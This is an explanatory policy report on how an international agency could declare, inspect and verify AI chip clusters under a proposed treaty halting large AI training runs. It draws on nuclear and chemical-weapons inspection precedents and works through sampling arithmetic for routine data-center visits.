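# Inspection and access powers for an international agency that monitors AI compute

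## What an inspection power consists of, and what inspectors would look for

A halt treaty is a proposed international agreement that would forbid AI training above a set scale until its parties judge it safe to resume. An international agency would check compliance by monitoring the specialized computer chips that training needs. No state has signed a halt treaty, and no such agency exists. The agency's inspectors would need a legal right to enter data centers, count hardware and read records. The treaty would have to define that right for both announced visits to known sites and sudden visits to buildings that another government finds suspicious.

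Governments have so far agreed to much less than this. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue about AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes both as confidence-building measures, since neither comes with any means of verification or enforcement. The incident channel was still not working by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported later that month.

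The treaty texts therefore come from researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete example agreement with commentary. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the agreement, referred to here as the MIRI draft. MIRI wants states to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until they can manage the risks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

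### Why halt treaties control chips

An AI model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers, and inference uses the finished model, for instance to answer a question. The MIRI draft restricts training but allows existing models to keep running, so inspectors have to establish which of the two the chips in use are doing. The wiring is one clue, because with the algorithms of 2025, training needs much more bandwidth between chips than inference does.

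The scale of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use total computation as a proxy, which an outsider can also hope to check. According to MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft, the practical reason to start with hardware is that software is much harder to monitor, while AI chips pass through a few bottlenecks. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines TSMC needs. China's emerging domestic supply chain is already an exception. Data centers and their power supplies are also visible from outside, and War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* adds that an agreement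 could compel a data center's operator to produce logs of its use.

Chips differ in speed, so treaty drafters convert them to a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip that performs about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format. MIRI puts that at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. The unit measures speed and FLOP measures a total, and a simple product connects them:

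total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

A treaty that controls only training has a weakness, because it assumes that running existing models is tolerably safe. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that the models of that date did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through inference alone. Newer models cast more doubt on that judgment than on any other in the draft. Scher and colleagues write that if a model could substantially automate AI development, controls would have to extend to inference and would become more invasive. Inspectors would then need to know what a model was working on, not only that nobody was training it.

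### The MIRI draft and two other proposals

The MIRI draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which is further training of an existing model. Nobody can recall the many large models that developers have released openly, but a treaty can still forbid large modifications to them. These limits are low by industry standards. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at roughly four times that figure.

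The draft also defines a covered chip cluster, the smallest set of chips that a state must declare and open to monitoring. It is any set with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity whose chips are in one place, exchange data between machines at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. Three servers with eight H100s each qualify if they are in one building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one that a well-funded university lab might own. Scher and colleagues chose the threshold partly so that an owner who stayed within it could not complete a prohibited training run quickly. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed in an 8-bit format would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

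That margin shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that pace, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, or nine days on the same sixteen chips. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and allows the thresholds to be lowered later.

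The Coalition Technical Body, headed by a Director-General, does the agency's work of tracking chips, coordinating the monitoring of their use and proposing changes to the technical rules. An Executive Council oversees it and initially has two members, the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, appoints the Director-General and approves challenge inspections, in which inspectors examine a suspected site at another party's request. Either member can veto a decision of the technical body. In an emergency the Director-General can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

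Scher and colleagues kept the same thresholds and two-member council in the shorter version they presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and the May 2026 summary keeps them too. MIRI says the numbers are still best guesses. Its draft puts them in the treaty text for clarity, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection details to separate agreements between each state and the inspecting agency.

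A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same limits on training and nearly the same chip rules, with inspections of declared and suspected sites, but it puts a more conventional international organization in charge. All parties would meet in a conference, and a council of fifteen, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, would decide by majority. The organization itself would monitor chips, whereas in the MIRI draft the parties do the monitoring and the technical body coordinates them.

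*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same ceiling as the MIRI draft two years later, and regulation from 10²¹ FLOP upward. However, Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while the MIRI draft counts 16-bit equivalents or the raw total, whichever is higher. Under Miotti's treaty, states would report the size and location of their large concentrations of hardware and promise to negotiate in good faith about a protocol for independent evaluators and about the agency itself. The treaty does not specify how much notice inspectors must give or who can refuse them entry.

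### Correct and complete

Miotti's monitoring article does, however, separate two tasks that any inspectorate would face. One is to verify that the hardware in declared facilities is not training anything above the limit. The other is to detect facilities that a state has kept secret. Nuclear inspectors speak of the correctness of a declaration, meaning that what it contains is true, and its completeness, meaning that it leaves nothing out. Both tasks would remain under a weaker treaty. *Proving the Negative* examines an agreement that would only require states to announce large training runs in advance, and inspectors would still have to check the announced runs and look for others.

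Suppose a state has declared one data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and another government suspects it of running a second, undeclared site with 10,000. At the 2025 price, the chips alone would cost about $3 billion at the first site and $300 million at the second. At the declared site, inspectors would check whether the declaration is correct, which is laborious but can be finished. They can compare the installed chips with the declared list, and then compare what the chips are doing with what the operator reported.

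Inspectors cannot learn whether there are undeclared sites by visiting the declared one, however often they go. Searching a warehouse and finding it empty rules out only that warehouse, so inspectors need leads from other sources, such as sales records, power consumption, satellite images or an informant. Scher and colleagues think that sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find those down to around 10,000. They call the prospects unclear at 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The suspected site is therefore near the lower end of what they expect intelligence services to find, yet it holds 625 times the capacity that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep unmonitored.

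It would also be large enough to break the treaty quickly. The first two times in the top row below come from Scher and colleagues, and the rest are calculated from the same assumptions.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | 10²⁴ FLOP (prohibition begins) | 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 10,000 (suspected site) | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |
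| 100,000 (declared site) | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | 28 hours |

Large clusters rarely run this efficiently, so a violator would usually need longer than these times. For comparison with the last column, MIRI's summary counts about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, the first of which was GPT-4.

### The parts of an access power

States have written such powers before, for nuclear material, chemical weapons and missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons and monitors more than 700 declared facilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical sites and monitors the destruction of stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 with 193 parties. The United States and the Soviet Union sent their own inspectors to each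 other's sites, without an agency, under their missile treaties, chiefly the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991.

The right to inspect is made up of separate terms, and one restrictive term can cancel several generous ones. One term sets what triggers a visit, which may be a fixed schedule, a decision by the agency's own staff, or another state's suspicion. The host can always refuse entry, whatever the treaty provides, but a treaty may also give a council the right to stop a visit lawfully before any inspector travels. In the MIRI draft, challenge inspections need the approval of a council on which the United States and China each hold a veto, so either country could block an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory.

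The places inspectors may enter matter as much. A right to enter declared data centers does not cover the undeclared 10,000 chips, and if the agreement refers only to "the site", it leaves open whether that means the computer hall, the whole building or everything inside the fence. The notice inspectors must give and the time they may stay also matter. According to the table above, the declared data center could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day, so the run could be over before inspectors who gave a day's notice arrived. They would then depend on whatever records the operator had kept.

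The number of inspections allowed can determine whether states agree on a treaty. *Proving the Negative* recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so both sides needed visits, but both knew that inspectors could also use them to spy. Neither side based its figure on a technical calculation. The negotiators failed to agree on the number of inspections and on other points, and that year's treaty did not ban underground tests.

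The same fear limits what inspectors may see and take away. War on the Rocks argues that in AI any increase in assurance may expose something of strategic value, and that limiting this exposure always leaves some doubt. The MIRI draft, for example, lets the technical body's staff examine the code and data of a monitored training run but forbids inspectors to carry data or storage devices out of the building. How much a host will show depends partly on who the inspectors are. The IAEA and the OPCW employ international staff who answer to the organization. Inspectors under the missile treaties answered to the rival government, which gave that government more reason to believe them and the host more reason to restrict their access. The MIRI draft uses both kinds, and it requires an American and a Chinese inspector on site to approve a monitored run in writing before it can start.

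The last term sets the consequences of a refusal. Under the MIRI draft, if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about what the chips in a declared data center are doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved means must confirm that they stay off. At the suspected site, nobody can identify chips to switch off until someone has been inside, so the consequences have to fall on the state. The draft's responses to violations in general range from extra monitoring through sanctions to targeted cyber or military operations against a facility that is developing superintelligence.

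## Declarations of chips, sites and training runs

Inspectors who count 96,000 chips in a data center learn little unless they know how many to expect. If the state declared 100,000, they can ask where the other 4,000 went. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that under American export controls, too, inspectors can confirm that the right chips are in a building only if they have a record of which chips belong there. A declaration also makes cheating easier to prove, because the agency can act on a false entry without first finding out what the missing chips were computing.

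Checks on how chips are used also depend on declarations, because they cover only the chips the agency monitors. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a violator might develop forbidden training methods on a small secret cluster and then do the heavy training on a larger, monitored one. Inference needs few chips, so the agency could be confident in its checks on inference only if it monitored virtually every relevant cluster.

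### What the MIRI draft requires

The MIRI draft gives each state 120 days after entry into force to find its covered chip clusters, bring them into declared facilities and send the technical body a register. The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where these exist, and their interconnects (the links that carry data between chips). The state must send an update at least every 90 days. It must also announce any planned transfer of AI chips, even within its own borders, at least 14 days ahead. The transfer needs the technical body's approval, and inspectors may watch it. In an emergency, the state can move chips first and report as soon as practicable.

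*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, argues against a treaty that instead requires states to declare data centers. A rule covering every data center above 5 megawatts, for example, would include sites that run classified government networks, and most of the declared sites would contain no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data-center power went to work other than AI.

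The state must separately declare any training run above 10²² FLOP before it begins, and provide the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors can check the estimate against the run's duration. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s would finish a run declared at 5 × 10²³ FLOP in about six days. If the same run is still going at full speed after twelve days, it has passed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit.

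The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for small clusters. In an appendix to the draft, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but they allow two years for the rest. So even an honest state would probably submit an incomplete first register, and the agency could not easily tell a slow search from deliberate concealment. The commentary mentions staged deadlines as an alternative but says they might give states more opportunity to hide chips.

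### Declarations under earlier treaties

The nearest nuclear precedent is the Additional Protocol. States can voluntarily add it to their safeguards agreements, which let the IAEA check their nuclear material. The IAEA approved the model text in 1997, after Iraq had left facilities out of its declarations. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024) lists what a state that adopts the protocol must report: every part of its nuclear fuel cycle from uranium mines to waste sites, all buildings on a nuclear site, related research, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Because the declarations cover so much, the IAEA can compare entries, such as one country's exports and another's imports. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) sets out a standard form.

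The United States and China, the two governments that matter most to a halt treaty, have accepted fewer obligations than the model text contains. The American protocol excludes activities with direct national security significance, and China reports only on its nuclear trade and cooperation with states that have no nuclear weapons.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state declares any chemical weapons it has, with their location and a detailed inventory, and any plants that have produced them since 1946. Scher and colleagues count 97 declared production facilities. The state also reports on civilian plants that handle listed chemicals above set quantities. Commercial data centers are more like these civilian plants.

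START I is the precedent for declaring military assets to a rival. The United States and the Soviet Union attached a database of missiles, launchers and bombers to the treaty, and exchanged coordinates and site diagrams under a separate classified agreement. A chip register would need similar protection, because an attacker could use a list of every large AI cluster and its coordinates to choose targets.

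The deadlines differ widely. Those for the Additional Protocol come from a fact sheet by the US National Nuclear Security Administration (2020).

| Agreement | First declaration | Regular update | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Within 120 days | At least every 90 days | Chip transfers 14 days ahead; monitored training runs before they start |
| Additional Protocol | Within 180 days | By 15 May each year | Exports, within 60 days of each quarter's end |
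| Chemical Weapons Convention | Within 30 days | Yearly | Newly planned activities at declared plants |
| START I | Attached to the treaty | Every six months | Individual changes as they occur |

All of these agreements need a way to correct mistakes. In nuclear accounting, a state that corrects a report must identify the entry it is changing, so the original error stays on file. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA may visit a site to resolve a question or inconsistency in what the state declared. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ten days to answer another party's request for clarification. START I had a joint commission where the two governments could raise such questions. According to MIRI's summary, its draft allows five days to answer an inquiry, after which the Executive Council may arbitrate.

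Article V of the draft, which creates the register, has no separate procedure for honest mistakes. A register with hundreds of thousands of serial numbers will contain mistakes, and a state may hesitate to report its own if a correction could count as evidence of a violation.

### A specimen entry

The table below shows an invented entry for the declared data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents, using the five fields in the MIRI draft.

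| Field | Specimen entry | From outside | On site | From sales records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Coordinates and building plan | Yes, by satellite | Yes | Delivery address at most |
| Type | Nvidia H100 | No | Yes | Type sold |
| Quantity | 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers | Rough estimate from power and cooling | Yes, by counting | Number sold to this owner |
| Serial numbers | List of 100,000 numbers | No | Whether listed chips are present | Whether the list omits chips the owner bought |
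| Interconnects | Eight chips per server; 400 gigabits per second per chip between servers | No | Yes | Network equipment sold |

Avellar and Grunewald describe a method that may improve some of the outside checks. It estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer a trusted server nearby. The method could confirm the location of chips in operation, but it is little help while chips are being shipped or stored.

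Declarations need not include a site's power capacity, though it would give outside observers another figure to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, so a site with 100,000 would draw roughly 100 megawatts. Hiding another 10,000 chips in the same building would raise that draw by only a tenth, and changes in workload or weather could mask the increase. To rule out hidden rooms, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the building with its design, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

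Sales records are the only systematic way to learn whether the owner left chips off the list, but they are scattered. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them, while others pass through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, then distributors and small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow every chip through this network. They propose tracing a random sample through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse logs, though they rate the method's effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents. American export filings record cumulative shipments and do not show what is in a building today. The closest existing equivalent to a chip register is an American requirement that certain approved foreign data centers keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

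### How errors and evasion would show

The agency can spot a late update as soon as the deadline passes, but lateness alone proves little. A mismatch after a transfer is more informative. Nuclear accountants compare the quantity a shipper recorded with the quantity the receiver measured, and the agency could likewise compare the serial numbers of chips sent and received. If a chip has left one site's register but not appeared in another's, inspectors know which chip to ask about and when it was last accounted for.

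Splitting a cluster is harder to spot. The owner of 10,000 H100s could spread them over 625 sites with 16 in each, and every set would be small enough to stay off the register. The MIRI draft forbids states from breaking up clusters for this purpose, rotating chips among sites or networking the small sets together. Evidence of splitting would be a single buyer behind many small purchases, or heavy data traffic between the sites.

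The Additional Protocol's reporting rule for uranium is a useful model for chips held in small sets. A state must report each location with more than ten metric tons of uranium that is not yet pure enough for making fuel. It must also add up the smaller stocks of more than one ton and report the national total if it exceeds ten tons. A similar rule applies to repeated small exports to one country. The MIRI draft only requires "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and aggregation of chips in small sets. A duty to report each owner's total would make it less attractive to split up chips to avoid reporting.

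A state could also list working chips as scrap and move them elsewhere. The draft therefore treats broken and surplus chips as functional until the technical body certifies their destruction, and it generally bans salvaging their parts. Warning signs would include a missing certificate, an unusually high failure rate, or the serial number of a supposedly destroyed chip appearing on a working machine.

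The opposite deception is to keep listing chips that have left. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment already shipped. The serial numbers on such replicas would match the register, so inspectors have to check that the machines work.

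Some disagreements would be about what belongs on the register. The draft's definition of AI chips includes hardware built for other purposes that can be "effectively repurposed", and according to a note in the text, an annex would have to make this more precise. Converting a chip into H100-equivalents depends on its rated speed, which for a new design may come only from the manufacturer. Scher and colleagues also expect military and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring of large computers unrelated to AI. A rival government would be unable to tell whether a site was left out because of such a dispute or to deceive. The technical body can clarify definitions, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes.

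### Finding what the register omits

The agency could start with open sources to find sites that a state has not declared. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI used such sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the 20.2 million, though that search covered just the largest facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest and leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

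Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about sales records, which they rate as very useful to international verifiers at every cluster size down to 16 H100-equivalents. They argue that even a classified government project has probably bought its chips through channels that investigators can trace at some point. Smuggling weakens this argument, because Chinese sales records may not include smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had probably entered China illegally by 2025. Governments could offer to buy smuggled chips, which would give the holders a reason to come forward.

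A state may also control the companies whose records would expose a false declaration. Most of Nvidia's competitors in China, for example, answer to the government that would submit the Chinese register. Records from other countries are harder for one government to falsify. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three companies, two South Korean and one American, produce the high-bandwidth memory used in frontier AI chips, so memory shipments could give a rough independent count of chips. Baker and colleagues would also use records from suppliers of other specialized data-center equipment.

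The physical signs of a cluster become weaker as it shrinks. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents in a building of about 2,000 square meters needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building of that size. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one of 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. They acknowledge that their figure of about 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single open analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

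Electricity records have a similar limit. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out to a utility, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines produce one too, so somebody still has to visit. A load of 100 kilowatts does not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. These estimates also depend on nobody trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

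The first register matters most because, if the agency tracks every new chip from the factory, a state can hide only chips it already had when the treaty began. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, but Scher and colleagues calculate that a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, too small for satellites to find reliably, could reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in under twelve days.

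## Routine inspections of declared data centers

A chip register contains only what the state chose to enter, so inspectors have to compare it with the hardware in the building. They would do this mainly through routine inspections, which are repeated at declared sites and don't require suspicion of wrongdoing. Nobody has yet inspected a data center under a halt treaty, but the IAEA has inspected nuclear plants this way for decades, and most of its procedures would carry over to a declared data center with 100,000 H100s.

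Article V of the MIRI draft gives inspectors the right to enter and physically inspect declared facilities. While states are moving their chips into these facilities, it also provides for on-site inspections and checks of documents and inventories. As an example of what access might mean, Scher and colleagues suggest that a team should be able to reach any covered chip cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a state keeps its chips in too many places to monitor, the technical body can require it to consolidate them further. Article V sets no notice period, frequency or length for routine visits, and Scher and colleagues leave many technical details to annexes that negotiators would still have to write.

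### Notice, arrival and the building plan

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for most safeguards agreements, shows how much an annex on routine data center inspections would have to settle. The IAEA proposes each inspector by name, and the state has 30 days to accept or reject them. Before a routine visit, the IAEA tells the state who is coming, which facility they will visit and for how long. State officials may accompany the inspectors as long as they do not delay the inspection. Inspectors may not operate equipment themselves and have to ask the operator to do it.

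At the data center, the team would first ask the operator not to move hardware during the visit. It would then compare the building with its declared plans. Nuclear inspectors call this step design information verification. States send the IAEA a description of each facility's purpose, capacity and layout as early as possible before nuclear material arrives, and they report relevant changes in advance. The IAEA uses the description to decide where to take measurements and place seals, and it may send inspectors to verify it.

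Inspectors could look for hidden rooms by measuring the outer walls and the rooms inside them and checking for floor area missing from the plan. They could also follow power cables, cooling pipes and optical fiber to the rooms they serve. A careful team should find a hidden hall for 10,000 chips, but it could miss a covered chip cluster of only three servers, which would fit in one storeroom cabinet. The search is easiest during construction, while pipes and cables are still exposed, but many large data centers would already be running when a treaty began. The MIRI draft does not expressly require states to submit building plans.

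This check is important because IAEA inspectors on a routine visit may examine the facility's records but may enter only agreed "strategic points", places chosen because they are useful for measurement or surveillance. In a data center these might be the loading dock, the computer halls, the network rooms and the spare-parts store. If the plan omits a room, that room will contain no strategic point, and inspectors will not be able to enter it on a routine visit.

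### How many chips to check

Reading 100,000 serial numbers would take weeks, so inspectors would check a random sample. The standard approximation for its size is:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of chips declared, d is the number missing, n is the number of checks and β is the accepted chance of not detecting that any are missing. If inspectors pick n entries from the register at random, each missing chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of not being picked. The chance that they pick none of the d missing chips is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

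If a site declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 are missing, inspectors who accept a 5 percent chance of failing to detect the loss need about 300 checks. If only 17 are missing, they need about 16,000 checks, nearly a sixth of the declared chips. Seventeen chips are just enough for a covered chip cluster, so an owner could remove them to build an undeclared one, and inspectors making 300 checks would have only a 5 percent chance of noticing.

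If each check takes five minutes, 300 checks take 25 hours of work, which four people can finish in a day, while 16,000 take about 168 eight-hour inspector-days. If the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts were all in sites of this size, one round of visits at the stricter standard would take about 34,000 inspector-days. For comparison, IAEA inspectors spent just over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to NEI Magazine.

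It is therefore not sensible to require every visit to detect a number of missing chips as small as the threshold for declaring a cluster. IAEA safeguards aim to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in time, and a chip agency would need a similar figure. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 17 chips would need almost two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP, 100 would need about four months and 1,000 less than twelve days. Detecting 100 missing chips would take about 3,000 checks, or 31 inspector-days, per visit. Checking smaller samples over repeated visits would take too long. A team making 300 checks has a 26 percent chance of detecting 100 missing chips, and it would take ten visits to raise that to 95 percent. With quarterly visits, that would take more than two years, long after the missing chips could have finished a prohibited run.

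### Choosing racks

Inspectors should draw their sample after they arrive and reveal each choice only when they reach the rack. Otherwise the operator could move working servers into the racks about to be checked. Once a rack is open, reading the rest of its chips takes little extra effort, so inspectors would probably sample whole racks.

If each rack holds four servers with eight chips each, the site has 3,125 racks. The same formula applies, with N as the number of racks and d as the number that have a gap. The result then depends on how the owner removed the chips:

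| Chips missing | Individual chips to check | Racks to check if each gap is in a different rack | Racks to check if the gaps are in as few racks as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 9 | 280 |
| 100 | 2,950 | 92 | 1,650 |
| 17 | 16,200 | 505 | 2,970 |

Sampling whole racks works very well against scattered removals. An owner who knew the method would instead empty a few racks completely, and inspectors would then have to open almost as many racks as if they had sampled single chips. Empty racks are easy to see, so the team should walk every aisle and count all the servers before sampling. The owner would then need replicas to fill the spaces. A busy rack of this kind draws roughly 32 kilowatts, so a power meter would also reveal a rack of dead replicas unless they contained heaters.

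Newer hardware is easier to count, but each missing unit is more serious. The MIRI draft lists a single Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack, which holds 72 chips, as a covered chip cluster. A site of 100,000 H100-equivalents built from these racks would have fewer than 1,400. Inspectors could examine every rack, but a single missing one would exceed the threshold several times over.

### Serial numbers, cables and seals

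In each chosen rack, the team would compare the serial numbers with the register. A label on the outside of a server is quick to read but easy to copy, as the replicas in the Super Micro case showed. The number stored in a chip's electronics is harder to fake, though the operator's own software would normally report it. Inspectors could also time a short calculation that they give the operator to run, because eight working H100s will finish it much sooner than cheaper substitutes. Every such test interrupts a customer's work, so the annex would need to specify how many tests inspectors may request.

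Inspectors would next check the interconnects by following the cables from the sampled racks to the network switches and comparing the number and speed of the ports with the register. The MIRI draft lets the technical body limit the bandwidth between chips so that a site can run existing models but cannot readily train new ones. Inspectors can tell from the wiring whether the limit is in place on the day they visit.

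Seals can let inspectors rely on what they verified during an earlier visit. If the team has verified a rack and finds its seal intact three months later, it does not need to read the chips again. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge, meaning an unbroken record of what is at a site and what has happened to it. The IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). After a long absence, inspectors start by checking the seals. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reports that the first goal of a return to Iran would be to see whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing.

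Seals work better on stored uranium than on servers in a working data center, because technicians would break a seal each time they opened a server to replace a failed part. The agency could seal what staff rarely touch, such as unused network ports and crates of spare chips, and keep sampling the racks that need frequent maintenance.

### Discrepancies and the report

Nuclear inspectors reconcile their accounts with a material balance, a method that would also work for chips. Suppose the previous count found 99,600 chips. Since then, 800 have arrived, 320 have left, and the technical body has certified the destruction of 80. The records should therefore show 100,000 chips, in 12,500 servers of eight chips each. The team counts 12,497 servers, so 24 chips are missing, which is enough for an undeclared cluster.

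The IAEA calls such a difference "material unaccounted for" and states it with limits of accuracy, because nobody can measure uranium powder or liquid exactly. Chips are whole objects, so a careful count has no comparable margin of error, and the operator should be able to explain any difference. The three servers may be at a repair shop, or a clerk may have entered a delivery twice. Inspectors would check the maintenance log and the spare-parts store, and ask the repair company.

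Inspectors would spend much of their time on record-keeping errors. A sample large enough to detect 1,000 missing chips would also detect 1,000 mistyped serial numbers, so if 1 percent of the entries were wrong, almost every visit would turn up an error. The agency could forgive such errors without accepting every excuse by giving the operator a fixed deadline to produce the chips or the paperwork. After the deadline, it would count any chips still unaccounted for as missing.

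The IAEA tells the state the results of its inspections and the conclusions it has drawn. It may not share what it learned with other governments, except for specific information it gives its Board of Governors, on which member states sit. In contrast, the MIRI draft requires the technical body to give the two leading members, the United States and China, everything it receives or generates, including inspection results, without filtering. A Chinese operator would have to assume that American officials would read the report on its data center, and so would have more reason to argue over what inspectors may record.

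### The limits states have set

States have accepted routine inspections of civilian industry on the condition that inspectors do not come too often or stay too long. IAEA agreements limit routine inspections to 50 inspector-days a year per reactor, or one sixth of an inspector-year. The IAEA pools these allowances across a country and can spend more time at one reactor than another, though the state may ask for consultations if it thinks inspections are too concentrated. The limits are higher for plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and they grow with the square root of the amount of material, so a plant with four times as much has twice the allowance.

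That square-root rule would be awkward for a chip agency. The number of checks needed to find a gap of fixed size grows in direct proportion to the number of chips declared, so inspectors following the rule would do a smaller share of the checks needed as data centers grew.

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits each inspection of a chemical plant. Its Verification Annex sets different terms for three groups of plants: plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals, which have limited commercial uses; plants that produce Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in bulk; and other plants that make organic chemicals.

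| Type of site | Minimum notice | Limit on length or effort | Limit on frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear site with up to 5 effective kilograms | One week | Minimum needed | One visit a year |
| Nuclear reactor | One week | 50 inspector-days a year, pooled nationally | No fixed number |
| Larger plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent | 24 hours | At least 450 inspector-days a year allowed | No fixed number |
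| Schedule 2 chemical plant | 48 hours | 96 hours per visit | Two visits a year |
| Schedule 3 or other chemical plant | 120 hours | 24 hours per visit | Two visits a year |

An effective kilogram is a unit that weights nuclear material by type and enrichment; for plutonium, it equals one kilogram. The IAEA may make some routine visits without notice. For the chemical plants in the last row, the total number of visits to a state each year also cannot exceed three plus 5 percent of the number of sites it has declared, or 20, whichever is lower.

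The inspection terms used for the chemical industry would be too weak for a large data center. Four inspectors could make 300 checks in a 24-hour visit, but 3,000 checks would require about ten people working around the clock. Five days' notice would also give an owner time to bring missing chips back from a nearby building. The IAEA's limits for plutonium plants are a better model, since 450 inspector-days a year would allow quarterly visits of 3,000 checks each and leave time to inspect the building and cables and look into discrepancies.

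The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, including some that were not routine inspections. El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* reports that they took place at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, an average of about two each. The OPCW inspected chemical industry sites 241 times in 2019, before the pandemic disrupted its work. These numbers are a poor guide to access in the countries that own most AI chips. In the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, the IAEA applies safeguards only at selected facilities, under agreements those states offered voluntarily.

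### What the chips did between visits

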